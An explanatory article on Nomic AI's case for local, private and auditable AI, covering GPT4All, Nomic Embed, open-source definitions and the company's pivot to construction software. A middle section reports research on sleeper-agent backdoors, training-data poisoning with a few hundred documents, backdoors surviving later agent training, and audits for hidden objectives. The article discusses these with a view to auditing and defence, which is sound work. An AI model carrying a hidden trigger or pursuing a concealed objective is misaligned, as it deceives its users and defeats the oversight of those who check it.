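# Nomic AI's case for reproducible, private and local AI

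## Nomic AI and what it has argued for

Nomic AI is a New York software company that Brandon Duderstadt and Andriy Mulyar founded in 2022. It became widely known the following year for GPT4All, a free application that runs chatbots on an ordinary laptop. In its early years, the company argued that people should be able to run models on their own machines, keep their data to themselves, and see what went into the models they use. Since 2025, Nomic has turned to selling cloud-based software to architects, engineers and builders.

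### Founders, funding and first products

The founders had worked together at Rad AI, a medical AI startup. Duderstadt left a doctorate in biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins in 2018 to join the company, and built models there that summarized medical text. In *Towards Explainable and Accessible AI*, the abstract of a workshop talk, Duderstadt and Anand (2023) trace Nomic's mission to that job, which convinced Duderstadt that AI models had to become easier to explain and access.

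Mulyar spent nearly a year at Rad AI, part of it cleaning data, and then began a doctorate in interpretable machine learning at New York University. According to VCU College of Engineering's *Computer science alum is transforming how people think about AI* (2024), a profile by his undergraduate university, the difficulty of working with the huge datasets that developers use to train models drew him back to industry. He dropped out once Nomic had its first money. The company's name comes from a game in which the players vote to change the rules.

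That interest in datasets shaped Nomic's first product, Atlas, which draws maps of large collections of text, images or other material. Ben Schmidt, who joined from New York University in October 2022, had written deepscatter, a library for drawing very large, zoomable scatterplots in a web browser. In *New Directions*, Schmidt (2022) wrote that he met the founders through their contributions to the library and advised them while they turned their own copy of it into Atlas. The venture firm Contrary led a seed round that year. In *Investing in Nomic*, Chen (2023), an investor at Contrary, described the company at that stage as "still just a prototype and a grand vision."

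The larger round came in July 2023, after GPT4All had found an audience. Hu reported for Reuters in *Open-source AI model creator Nomic raises $17 million led by Coatue* that the deal valued Nomic, then a team of four, at $100 million. Contrary and Betaworks Ventures took part, and SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Nomic raises $17M to build its open-source alternative to GPT-4* (2023) also lists SV Angel, Story Ventures and Factorial Capital. Hu relayed the company's statement that more than 50,000 developers had used its products, while Nomic wrote in its own post about the round that the chatbot had more than 50,000 monthly active users. These descriptions are not interchangeable, because many people who try a free chat program are not developers.

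Nomic released Nomic Embed, its third well-known product, in February 2024. It is a family of models that turn text into numbers so that a computer can search and sort the text by meaning.

### The vocabulary of a release

The dispute about what AI developers should publish involves a few terms that all refer to parts of one process. A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a fairly standard recipe for combining them with the user's input. Training sets the weights. A program gives the model a piece of text with something missing, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer likelier, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The text is the *training data*, and the program, with all its settings, is the *training code*.

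Anyone with a trained model's weights and a computer with enough memory can run the model without seeing its training data or training code. A developer can therefore give away a working model while keeping secret how it was made, and many do. This is a *weights-only release*, often called "open-weight". A *fully open release* also includes the training data and training code, on terms that let others use them.

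*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, and it is the usual way to make a general model follow instructions or handle a specialist subject. It also complicates openness, because a team can publish everything about its own fine-tuning and still know nothing about the data used to train the original model.

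A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. An embedding model gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings, so a search for "tenant stopped paying" can find a paragraph about rent arrears that shares no words with it. In its launch post for Nomic Embed, Nomic (2024) named search, classification, clustering and retrieval-augmented generation among the uses of embeddings. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant passages and gives them to a language model before it answers.

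Atlas depends on the same idea. It takes an embedding for every item in a collection, reduces that long list of numbers to two coordinates, and plots them so that similar items appear near each other. Nomic's *Key Terms* calls this plot "the map". By mid-2023, as Chen recounts, the team had mapped 5.4 million popular tweets and the English-language Wikipedia. A person can zoom into such a map and find clusters of spam or duplicates that nobody would find by scrolling through rows. Nomic sold Atlas, so it had a business reason as well as a principled one to want people to look at training data.

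### Three claims, and why they come apart

In its early statements, Nomic used the words "accessible" and "explainable" to cover several different demands. Duderstadt and Anand complained that the best language models needed costly infrastructure, that people could reach them only through "rate-limited, geo-locked, and censored web interfaces", and that their makers published neither code nor technical reports. They offered GPT4All and Atlas as the remedies. It helps to separate the position into three claims, because evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

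Nomic's first argument is that models should run locally, on hardware the user controls. On the code-hosting site GitHub, Nomic describes its work as building tools to "run data-aware AI models on consumer computers." Part of the attraction is independence, because a model on a laptop has no rate limit and no company can withdraw it.

Nomic's second claim is that what users type, and the documents they let a model read, should stay private. The talk abstract does not mention privacy, but Nomic's funding post from the same year already called the chatbot "privacy-aware", and Sri Viswanath, a partner at Coatue, told Reuters that local models would matter more as people brought their own data to them, partly because of privacy. Privacy later became the main selling point. On its GPT4All page, Nomic promises "no cloud required, no data leaves your machine."

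Nomic's third claim, made in the funding post, is that "freely accessible code, datasets, documentation, and model weights are all crucial" if outsiders are to audit and explain AI. Mulyar told Reuters that people who build their own systems "need to be able to understand what data goes into those systems."

Privacy and auditability are separate properties. Privacy depends on where the user's text goes, while auditability, the ability of outsiders to inspect what a model learned from and how, depends on what the developer published, possibly years earlier.

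A lawyer who downloads a weights-only model and runs it on a laptop with no network connection can have it summarize a client's contract privately, because the contract stays on the laptop. But running the model locally doesn't let the lawyer audit how it was trained. The weights are billions of numbers with no index of sources, so the lawyer can't tell from them whether the training data included pirated books or the test questions that the developer cites as proof of the model's quality.

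Conversely, a model can be auditable without its use being private. If a developer publishes the weights, the training data and the code, anyone can examine every document in the training set. But a customer who uses the model through a hosted service sends each text to the provider's servers and gets the result back. The openness of the training data doesn't protect the customer's text, which isn't private unless the provider adds some further protection.

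In the post that announced Nomic Embed as open in its weights, data and code, Nomic wrote that "the best option" for using the model was its own paid hosted service. The company added that anyone could download the weights and run the model without restriction, and the programmer Willison noted in *Introducing Nomic Embed* that the model came in both forms. Recommending the paid service did not contradict the model's openness, because customers could still choose to run it privately.

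Local and private AI are more closely related, but a system can be one without the other. A program on a laptop can send copies of conversations back to its maker, so running it locally protects privacy only if it doesn't transmit them. A remote provider can offer some privacy by agreeing in a contract to delete what it receives, but the user has to trust that promise, which isn't necessary when the text never leaves the user's machine. A fully open model may also be too big to run on a consumer's computer, so publishing everything about a model doesn't guarantee that people can use it locally. The distinction between keeping data on one's own machine and trusting someone else to delete it matters a good deal for what Nomic sells today.

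### The turn to construction software

For about its first three years, Nomic sold general tools. Through the spring of 2025, its blog covered releases of GPT4All and new embedding models, along with uses of Atlas on data ranging from customer reviews to the social media posts of the US Congress. The last general-purpose post before Nomic's shift to architecture, engineering and construction (AEC) introduced an Atlas feature for data analysis on 9 April 2025. Nomic published *Announcing our AI in AEC White paper* (2025) on 20 August, and by early October its homepage headline was "AI for the Built World".

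Nomic formally announced the change on 3 November, saying that it was "sharpening its focus" and had been aligning its models and products to the new aim for six months (Nomic, 2025). That puts the start of the change at about May 2025. The company has since used the blunter word "pivot", on the page for a podcast appearance, *Verticalized AI for AEC* (Nomic, 2026).

Nomic already had some experience in construction. In October 2024, it featured the engineering consultancy Aurecon on its blog as an Atlas customer, and Nomic (2026) says the partnership goes back four years and helped shape the platform. Aurecon and the design firm Arcadis both invested in Nomic in September 2026, but Nomic did not disclose the amount.

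Mulyar explained why Nomic chose this industry in the November announcement, which he signed. The large AI laboratories, he argued, are good at work that is well documented on the internet, such as programming, but construction knowledge sits in private files, above all in drawing sets, which can run to hundreds of dense sheets that refer to one another. Standard tools for reading documents fail on these, he wrote, because image models lose too much detail at such resolutions and the errors then accumulate. He concluded that the field needed custom models and would "with high probability" stay out of the big laboratories' reach.

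That is a reasonable commercial case for entering construction, though its prediction looks less secure than its description. The podcast page from April 2026 compares training custom models with building on the large laboratories' models, and reports a discussion of why the "harness", the software around the model, matters most in construction. If so, much of Nomic's advantage lies in that software, and less in having models that others lack.

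In the announcement, Nomic gives no reason for moving away from its earlier program. It does not mention GPT4All, Atlas or local use, and it promises to release more models for the industry without saying whether it will also release their data and code. Nomic uses the word "open" again in the September 2026 post, where it calls for an "open and neutral intelligence layer". There, "open" means that software works with every vendor's files and systems, not that Nomic publishes how a model was made.

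Mulyar is now chief executive and signed both announcements under that title. Duderstadt was chief executive in December 2023, according to the biography printed with the workshop talk, and a speaker page for the developer conference Devoxx lists Mulyar as chief technology officer. The handover therefore took place between the end of 2023 and November 2025. Neither the company nor its founders appear to have explained it publicly, and Duderstadt's undated personal page, *Bio*, still uses the title co-founder and CEO.

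In late 2026 Nomic sells "agents", programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps. Its homepage advertises agents that look for conflicts between different trades' drawings, check plans against more than 380 building codes and standards, and take a first pass at submittals, the documents that contractors send to designers for approval. Its product page lists others that draft answers to the formal questions builders send designers during a project. In a company listing, Nomic gives prices of $1,000 and $6,000 a month. There is little evidence of how well the agents work. Nomic reports that 86% of participants in a trial with around 150 Arcadis engineers said it had changed how they approach their work, but this doesn't measure accuracy or time saved.

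The new product handles a customer's question very differently from the old one. According to Nomic's security page, the platform checks which files the user may see, pulls relevant passages from an index on Amazon's cloud, and sends them with the question to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose model writes the answer. All three companies work under zero-data-retention agreements, which oblige them to discard the material once they have replied. Nomic's own models, which the page calls "proprietary", also run on rented servers. The platform therefore does not run locally, and its privacy depends on contracts.

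In August 2025, Nomic's *Security* page still offered a fully isolated installation on a customer's own premises, by special agreement. The current page describes the service as one "without on-prem or customer-VPC deployments", meaning there is no version for the customer's own hardware or private cloud, although it invites firms to ask the sales team about alternatives. In March 2026, Nomic's site still presented GPT4All as a private and local chatbot, directly above an invitation to explore the construction platform.

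## Why Nomic says releasing the weights is not enough

Nomic first argued for publishing training data when it criticized GPT-4, a model that nobody outside OpenAI could download. Over the following year, Nomic's staff made the same criticism of developers who release their model weights but not their training data.

### GPT-4 and the missing dataset

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical report. In one paragraph, the company said it would give no further details about the model's size, hardware, computing budget, dataset or training method. Ben Schmidt, by then Nomic's vice president of information design, posted that paragraph on Twitter the same day with a thread of objections. The thread went viral, and he republished it eight days later in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023).

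Schmidt's main objection concerned training data, which by design shapes what a model writes. According to Schmidt, researchers who study datasets have consistently found that problems in the data carry over into the output. People therefore need to know what biases a model has learned to decide whether to use it and, above all, where not to use it. Schmidt wrote that OpenAI's choices "make this impossible."

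"Impossible" is too strong, because an employer can test whether a model treats job applicants fairly by submitting matched applications under different names and comparing the results, without seeing the training data. But people can only test for problems they think of, and looking through the data can help them think of more.

Schmidt also argued that OpenAI's past choices gave little reason to trust it. The company had chosen web pages for GPT-2 by their upvotes on the discussion site Reddit, then used that collection as a standard for filtering the much larger body of text used to train GPT-3. Nomic had mapped public re-creations of this material in Atlas, and Schmidt invited readers to see how easily they could find "awful stuff" there. Schmidt admitted having no idea whether OpenAI had filtered such pages out, and said readers didn't know either. The maps showed only the re-creations,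 and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how closely those matched the original.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its silence, competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, called them "self evident" in an interview with The Verge, excerpted on downes.ca. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name*, quotes him from the same interview conceding that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," though he expected that people would one day be able to do great harm with such models. The worry about harm is mainly a reason to withhold a capable model and the method of building it. It is a weaker reason to withhold a description of the dataset, which would help a well-funded rival but would not by itself give anyone a working GPT-4.

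In the same part of the report, OpenAI did commit to "independent auditing" and planned to share further technical details with additional third parties. Its disagreement with Schmidt was therefore partly about who should do the checking. He wanted anyone to be able to do it, not only auditors OpenAI chose.

Schmidt ended by suspecting a legal motive for hiding training data. Artists were then suing three AI companies, including Stability AI, over image generators that they said relied on a known dataset indexing billions of images from the web. Such a suit is harder to bring against a company that hides its data. Mollman notes that Sutskever did not reply when The Verge asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its training data. His silence proves little, but companies do have an incentive to keep their data secret. Developers who take Nomic's advice face the same incentive,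 because published training data gives potential plaintiffs a list to search.

### From closed models to weights-only releases

Nomic's founders made a general demand for auditable AI in July 2023, in the post announcing their funding round. They warned that a very small number of companies, with far more computing power than anyone else and "diminishing transparency", controlled large language models. Without "urgent action", they said, the benefits might become just as concentrated. They proposed an open-source ecosystem as the remedy.

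The post combines two problems, concentration and auditing, that need different remedies. Free weights do a good deal to reduce concentration but little to help auditors. Auditors get more help from free datasets, which are much less useful to a small company that can't afford the computing power to train on them. The post calls for releasing code, datasets, documentation and weights together, but doesn't explain what each contributes.

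Nomic's technical staff made the case in more detail when they released their embedding model in February 2024. The first version of *Nomic Embed* (Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues, 2024) criticized other developers' secrecy only in general terms, but it included a table of competing models. In that table, jina-embeddings-v2 and E5-Mistral, both free to download, each had a "No" for code and for data.

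In the more specific 2025 journal version, Nussbaum and colleagues write that E5's developers explained that they cleaned their training data by training a model on a large, noisy collection of text pairs and then using it to remove the bad ones. But the developers did not describe that filtering model or the data behind it, and they released neither training code nor training data. According to the same passage, the GTE and Jina teams did not detail where the data for the main stage of training came from or how they had filtered it, and they did not release their training code.

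Filtering determines what data a model learns from. Nomic's filter discarded about half of the 470 million text pairs the team had collected. Nussbaum and colleagues first tried filtering with a small, widely used model, but found that it regularly rejected good pairs that had few words in common. Two teams could start with the same public text and train on quite different datasets, and a reader who knew only the sources would not see the difference.

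Nomic chose a GTE model as the replacement filter, one of the models the report criticizes for their undisclosed data sources. Outsiders can therefore see which pairs the filter kept, but they can't fully audit the model itself.

### The sleeper-agents argument

The first version of the Nomic Embed report also made a safety argument, based on Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study, published a month earlier. In that study, researchers trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input. Later safety training failed to remove this hidden behavior, called a backdoor. Nussbaum and colleagues cited the study as evidence that it is dangerous to deploy models that nobody can audit from end to end. The journal version omits the argument and doesn't cite the study, but it still gives "end-to-end auditability" as a reason for releasing the data.

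The argument has some force because ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. Testers can't try every phrase that might trigger one, and a model that contains one may otherwise work normally. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors in language models and found that their average scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one point of clean models' scores. But if an attacker planted the backdoor through the training data, the examples that created it must be in that data, and someone with the full dataset can at least look for them.

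The fewer poisoned documents an attacker needs, the harder they would be to find. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

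Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to train the models to act as agents that carry out commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this later training. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, their largest model produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on about 92% of test prompts. The figure was 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger. The models were small by commercial standards, but the attack worked better on the larger ones.

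So few planted documents would be hard to find in Nomic's data. After filtering, the main stage of training used about 235 million text pairs, so 250 planted pairs would be roughly one in 940,000. A person reading one pair every second without stopping would need more than seven years to read them all. Nomic also published an Atlas map of 5 million of the pairs, but if the planted ones were scattered at random, the map would contain about five of them. Software can search much faster, but it has to be told what to look for. Hu and colleagues found that the most effective poisoned documents were written as ordinary prose, and they conclude that a filter would have to catch almost every one.

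All of this concerns models that write text. Souly and colleagues did not test embedding models, which may need more poisoned examples or fewer. An embedding model can also do much less harm, since it only turns text into numbers. A backdoor might push a chosen passage up or down in search results, but it couldn't make the model write malicious code or run a command. The sleeper-agents study therefore supported auditing chatbots more strongly than auditing the model Nomic was releasing.

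Published data is more useful once somebody suspects a problem. If users notice that a model reacts strangely to some phrase, anyone can search the dataset for it, trace the documents to their source, and train a new model without them. If only the weights are released, only the developer can do this. Souly and colleagues similarly defend their decision to publish by arguing that the attacker has to move first and the defender can inspect the dataset afterwards.

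An experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), gives some support to this view. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective. The teams also differed in how much access they had to the model itself, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the data. In some tests, automated auditors have succeeded without any training data by using newer tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text. These tools need the model's weights, so they also strengthen the case for a weights-only release.

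Auditing published data also assumes that the developer is honest. In the sleeper-agents study, the researchers planted backdoors in the models they trained. A malicious developer could do the same and leave the incriminating examples out of the published dataset. Outsiders who retrained the model on that dataset might never notice the omission, because their model would score about the same, but it would not have the backdoor. Against a dishonest developer, then, publishing the data and code helps mostly by letting people replace the suspect model, provided someone is willing to pay for the retraining.

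### Whether an open model must include its data

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was drafting a definition of open-source AI. Contributors argued on its forum over whether developers should have to release their training data, and whether anyone would pay to retrain a model. In the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a contributor called stefano, who defended the draft, wrote that nobody was rebuilding OLMo or Pythia, two language models with public training data, just to confirm that it could be done. The makers of the Debian operating system do rebuild software packages from source before shipping them. But retraining a model, stefano argued, takes time and money, earns no academic credit, and "is not going to generate an identical system anyway."

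The last point is correct. Software developers can check a program by rebuilding it and comparing the two copies bit by bit, but this doesn't work for models because two training runs will normally produce different weights. Another contributor, juliaferraioli, replied that a retrained model should still give statistically similar results, and that people need to be able to retrain even if few do so now. The objection about cost depends on the model. Almost no one can retrain a leading chatbot, but Nussbaum and colleagues say that fully training Nomic Embed takes about a week on a single eight-processor server. And stefano acknowledged that people might retrain a model to fix a security problem, such as a backdoor.

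Auditors can do much of their work without retraining a model. In the same thread, a supporter of mandatory data pointed to *What's In My Big Data?*, a project whose researchers searched large public datasets and found material from well-known benchmarks. The researchers needed only access to the data to find this overlap, which matters because a model that has seen test questions in training can score well without being more capable.

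Another thread, *Training data access*, raised a different objection. It doubted that anyone could train a strong language model entirely on openly licensed text. If the definition required such data, few models would qualify beyond "toy examples" and research models of limited use. It added that American fair-use law might let developers train on copyrighted text, but that they generally couldn't then offer the text to others on open terms.

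This could happen even to a model trained on public data, such as Pythia. Its developers used a dataset called the Pile, whose hosts stopped distributing it after a copyright complaint. stefano asked how Pythia should now be classified. One reply said that a processed copy of the data was still available online. Another contributor wrote that if good open datasets were scarce, people should put time and money into making more of them "instead of lowering the bar."

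BigDATAwire (2024) reported in October that the Open Source Initiative had settled on a compromise. Version 1.0 of its definition requires a developer to release the weights and the complete code for training and for filtering the data. For the data itself, the developer must provide enough information for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", including a full description of all the data used and lists of where to get any that is public or for sale.

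The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* goes further and states that developers must share any data that others may legally copy and pass on. It exempts material such as medical records, which a developer may only describe. It argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche. In the forum thread *Case-in-Point*, a critic of the draft asked what "equivalent" meant and how much room "substantially" left, and predicted that the vagueness would mostly help large companies avoid scrutiny.

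Even this compromise excludes models released only as weights. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. If Nussbaum and colleagues describe E5, GTE and Jina correctly, those models would fail too, because their developers withheld training code. The Initiative and Nomic agree that weights are not enough, but they differ over data that a developer can't lawfully share.

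The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued for the stricter standard in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* (2026), after Meta released an open-weight model that the New York Times called "open-source", in quotation marks. The model was apparently Muse Glimmer, whose August release Fortune covered in *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Marcus compares a weights-only release to a cake without the recipe, since people can add icing but can't change the ingredients. A developer who suspects that a model would be safer without Reddit posts can't remove them and retrain it. A regulator can't check the training data for instructions relevant to bioweapons, and a scientist can't tell how much of a model's output repeats its training data.

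Removing Reddit data from a large model means training it again, which few developers could afford even if they had the data. But the regulator and the scientist mainly need to search the data, so objections about the cost and inexactness of retraining hardly apply to them.

Marcus names the Allen Institute's OLMo and Nvidia's Nemotron as models that come with their data and recipes. They are evidence, though perhaps not decisive, against the prediction that a strict rule would leave only toy models. One forum contributor had complained that Dolma, the dataset used to train OLMo, included text whose licenses did not allow that use, so a developer can publish a dataset without clearing the rights to everything in it. Marcus suspects that copyright is part of the reason the largest companies release only weights. Schmidt had suspected much the same about OpenAI's silence three years earlier.

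## GPT4All and the argument for running models locally

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing its training data, Nomic released GPT4All, a chatbot that could run on an ordinary laptop, and published every example used to fine-tune it. This was Nomic's first attempt to meet its own standard, and it fell short because the team had built the model from two things that other companies controlled.

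### The first model

Nomic needed a large set of questions with good answers, and it got the answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that programmers could pay to use. *GPT4All*, the project's first technical report (by Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues), describes collecting about a million prompts and replies between 20 and 26 March 2023. The prompts came from three public collections, one of them made up of questions from the programming site Stack Overflow.

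The team loaded the pairs into Atlas, Nomic's mapping tool, and deleted those where GPT-3.5-Turbo had failed to answer or had returned malformed text, leaving 806,199 pairs. On the map, a collection called P3 formed large, dense clusters of near-identical pairs because many of its prompts drew very short answers. The team removed all of P3, leaving 437,605 pairs.

The team used these to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. To save money, they left Meta's weights unchanged and trained only a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA. A run took about eight hours on a rented eight-processor server and cost about $100. Development had cost about $1,300, of which $800 went to rented processors, including several failed runs, and $500 to OpenAI fees. The team estimated that producing the models took about four days of work.

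At first there was little evidence that the model was any good. The team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting a reference answer, and GPT4All scored better than a similar model that a volunteer had posted online. They called this test "in no way exhaustive." When they later ran seven standard reasoning tests, GPT4All averaged 60.3, slightly below the 61.0 that LLaMA 7B averaged without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had made LLaMA behave like an assistant but had not improved its reasoning on these tests.

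Nomic published the training code, weights and data, including the P3 pairs it had rejected, so anyone with $100 could repeat the fine-tuning. But most of the model's abilities came from LLaMA, whose training data Meta had described but not released. Meta had also licensed LLaMA for research only, so nobody could lawfully use GPT4All commercially.

The answers posed a separate problem because they came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a proprietary model, and OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from developing models that competed commercially with OpenAI. An auditor could read all 437,605 pairs and find a slanted answer, but couldn't trace the slant to anything in OpenAI's training data. Ben Schmidt, a member of the team, had attacked OpenAI's secrecy about such data on 14 March, six days before the team began collecting the answers.

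### From making models to distributing them

In one week, more than 20,000 GitHub users starred, or bookmarked, the project. Many visitors wanted a model they could use at work, so Nomic repeated the procedure with GPT-J, an older model whose license allowed commercial use. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) report in *GPT4All-J* that they enlarged the dataset to about 800,000 examples, partly with prompts for poems, songs and stories, because earlier versions tended to discuss how they would write a poem instead of writing one. A training run cost about $200, and computing for all the experiments cost about $5,000.

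GPT4All-J was the closest Nomic's chatbots came to a fully open release. Nomic again published its data, code and weights, this time under a license that let anyone use the model. GPT-J's developers had trained that base model on the Pile, the public dataset also used for Pythia, so outsiders could examine the original training text as well. However, the answers in Nomic's training data still came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Nomic repeated its warning about OpenAI's terms. Those terms bound Nomic as OpenAI's customer, but it is less clear whether they bound someone who only downloaded the finished model.

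GPT4All-J was more open than the version built on LLaMA, but it averaged 58.2 on the seven reasoning tests, two points lower. Nomic went back to LLaMA for its next model, Snoozy, this time with 13 billion weights, because LLaMA scored better than GPT-J. Snoozy averaged 65.3, the best of any model that GPT4All then supported, but LLaMA was licensed only for research.

Soon afterwards, Nomic stopped competing with other model developers and focused on compressing their models and making them easy to use. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues explain in *GPT4All*, a November 2023 paper that looks back on the project, that organizations with "ever more resources" were releasing their own models, and that users kept asking for compressed versions to run at home. By August 2023 the application supported more than 35 of these models.

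Nomic later advertised "over 1000 open-source language models", including LLaMA and Mistral, on its product page, *Run Large Language Models Locally*. Many of these are weights-only releases. The instructions in Nomic's *GPT4All* use the example of Llama 3, which Meta distributes under its own license.

GPT4All's move to distributing models did not affect the privacy claim, because a downloaded model runs on the user's laptop regardless of who made it, but it weakened the claim about open data. Users who care about auditing can still choose a suitable model, but the application does not require them to. One such model is OLMoE, from the Allen Institute's OLMo family, which Nomic added support for in February 2025.

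By then the company was also defining accessibility more narrowly than before. In Qualcomm's *Nomic GPT4ALL and Embeddings*, a March 2025 post about bringing the application to laptops with Qualcomm chips, Andriy Mulyar calls accessibility a core value and defines it as letting people run models on "as many devices as possible."

Nomic kept the application itself open, publishing its code under the MIT license, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it. Programmers can therefore test the privacy claim by checking what the application sends over the network. The code does not show what went into training Llama 3.

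### How a model fits on a laptop

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to keep all of its weights in memory. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 GB for its weights alone. Many laptops have only 8 or 16 GB of memory in total.

Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, records a scaling factor for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Each weight takes half a byte, so 7 billion of them take about 3.5 GB. The rounding introduces small errors. In its documentation, Nomic describes 4-bit models as much faster than 16-bit ones but "slightly worse".

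Real files are somewhat larger than this calculation predicts, partly because of the scaling factors. The 4-bit version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights should take 4 GB, but the file is 4.66 GB, and Nomic lists 8 GB of memory as required to run it. The operating system uses some of the remaining memory, and so does the conversation, which takes up more as it grows. Nomic warns on the project's wiki that if a model doesn't fit in memory, the computer starts using its disk as overflow and slows down substantially.

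A model with 70 billion weights needs about 35 GB of memory even at 4 bits per weight, which is more than most laptops have. People who run models at home therefore usually give up some quality for privacy.

### A question's path through LocalDocs

The provider of a hosted chatbot may keep a user's prompt, an employee or a hacker may read it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. If the model runs entirely on the user's own laptop, there is no copy of the prompt elsewhere.

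This matters most when the prompt includes someone's documents. In July 2023, Nomic added LocalDocs, a feature that lets a model draw on files on the same computer. Suppose a lawyer points it at a folder of leases. According to Nomic's *LocalDocs* (2025), part of the application's documentation, the software divides the files into short snippets and uses one of Nomic's embedding models, running on the laptop, to turn each snippet into a list of numbers. The lawyer then asks when a certain tenant may leave early.

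GPT4All also converts the lawyer's question into numbers and finds the snippets whose numbers are most similar. It then adds those snippets to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them. Below the answer, the lawyer can see which files the snippets came from. If the language model is also local, the whole process works without an internet connection.

Retrieval limits how good the answer can be. Nomic's *Settings* (2025) lists defaults of 512 characters per snippet and at most three snippets per prompt, so the model sees about 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, of the lawyer's files. That may be enough to find a termination clause, but it is far too little to summarize a long lease, and the model could easily miss an exception on another page. Users can raise both limits, but answers then take longer.

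In September 2024, the University of British Columbia (UBC) evaluated version 3.2.1 of the application for instructors who wanted to work with personal information or intellectual property. They may not enter such material into an online service that has not had a privacy assessment. UBC's *On-Device Usage of: gpt4all* allows them to run GPT4All on their own devices and confirms that processing happens locally. Because LocalDocs stores unencrypted snippets of users' documents, it also advises instructors to delete their documents and chats when they have finished. Running the application locally keeps documents from an AI provider, but someone who steals the laptop and gets past its login could read them.

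### What can still leave the device

Nomic's promise that no data leaves the user's machine holds if the user runs downloaded models and keeps the default settings, but the application has four features that send information elsewhere.

Two of them appear when a person first opens the program. In the application's 2024 code, a welcome window stays open until the user answers yes or no to two requests, one for anonymous usage statistics and one for permission to send chats to the "datalake", a collection Nomic set up to gather training data from volunteers. The window warns people who agree to share their chats that they should have "no expectation of chat privacy", because anyone will be able to download the chats. Nomic's *gpt4all datalake* repeats the warning and says that contributors can be credited by name or stay anonymous, though a chat without a name attached can still identify someone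 who has pasted a signed contract into it.

The datalake also exposes a conflict between Nomic's aims of open training data and privacy, since people who contribute real conversations have to give up their privacy. Asking permission is a fair way to handle this. But in the 2024 window, Nomic told volunteers that their chats would improve future GPT4All models, after it had already shifted its effort away from training them.

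LocalDocs has a setting that sends documents to Nomic's servers to create the embeddings faster. It is off by default and requires an account key, so users are unlikely to turn it on by accident.

Remote models are the larger exception. In the code from early 2025, Nomic offers connections to OpenAI, Mistral, Groq (which runs open-weight models on its own hardware) and any other compatible service. The available models include several with 70 billion weights, which few laptops could hold, and GPT-4, whose secrecy had prompted Schmidt's complaint. A user who picks one of these sends every prompt to the provider. LocalDocs adds snippets of the user's files to the prompt, so private passages would be sent too, even if the laptop had done all the embedding.

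Nomic chose its words more carefully in July 2024, when it wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it was "imperative that users have the option of a private experience". This wording is accurate, since the application offers privacy as an option.

### Usage and development

In the same July 2024 post, Nomic claimed more than 250,000 monthly active users, 65,000 GitHub stars and 70,000 monthly downloads of its Python package, which lets programmers use the models in their own software. The number of users was five times the 50,000 it had reported the previous August. Nomic had said then that it collected user data only from people who opted in, but it did not explain whether the new figure left out everyone who declined or included an estimate of their number. Qualcomm repeated the 250,000 figure in March 2025, and it was still on Nomic's product page that September, so it is weak evidence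 of usage after mid-2024.

The latest release appears to be version 3.10.0, from 24 February 2025. Its first listed improvement made remote models easier to set up. Developers had made only four more changes to the main code by June. The last update recorded by the software index Ecosyste.ms was on 19 March 2025, shortly before Nomic began its move into construction software.

Development seems to have stopped since then, although Nomic does not appear to have announced an end to the project. In January 2026, the download site SourceForge still listed version 3.10.0 as the newest. In November 2026, Nomic's package page, *Python GPT4All*, still offered version 2.8.2, which predates the 2025 releases of the application.

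This tests the argument that local software makes people independent of its supplier. A company that loses interest in a hosted chatbot can switch it off. People who installed GPT4All can keep using it with the models they have already downloaded, and the license allows other programmers to take over the code. But an abandoned program gradually becomes less useful, since newer kinds of model may not run in it. It may also become less safe, because nobody is fixing security flaws in software that opens PDFs and files from the internet.

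### The misuse objection

The features that make a local model private also make it hard to police. A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, notice that a customer is asking how to culture a pathogen, and close the account. Nobody can do this for a model on someone's laptop, or recall the weights once people have copied them. Nomic's first model may also have refused less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose outputs it was trained on, because the team had removed refusals from the training data.

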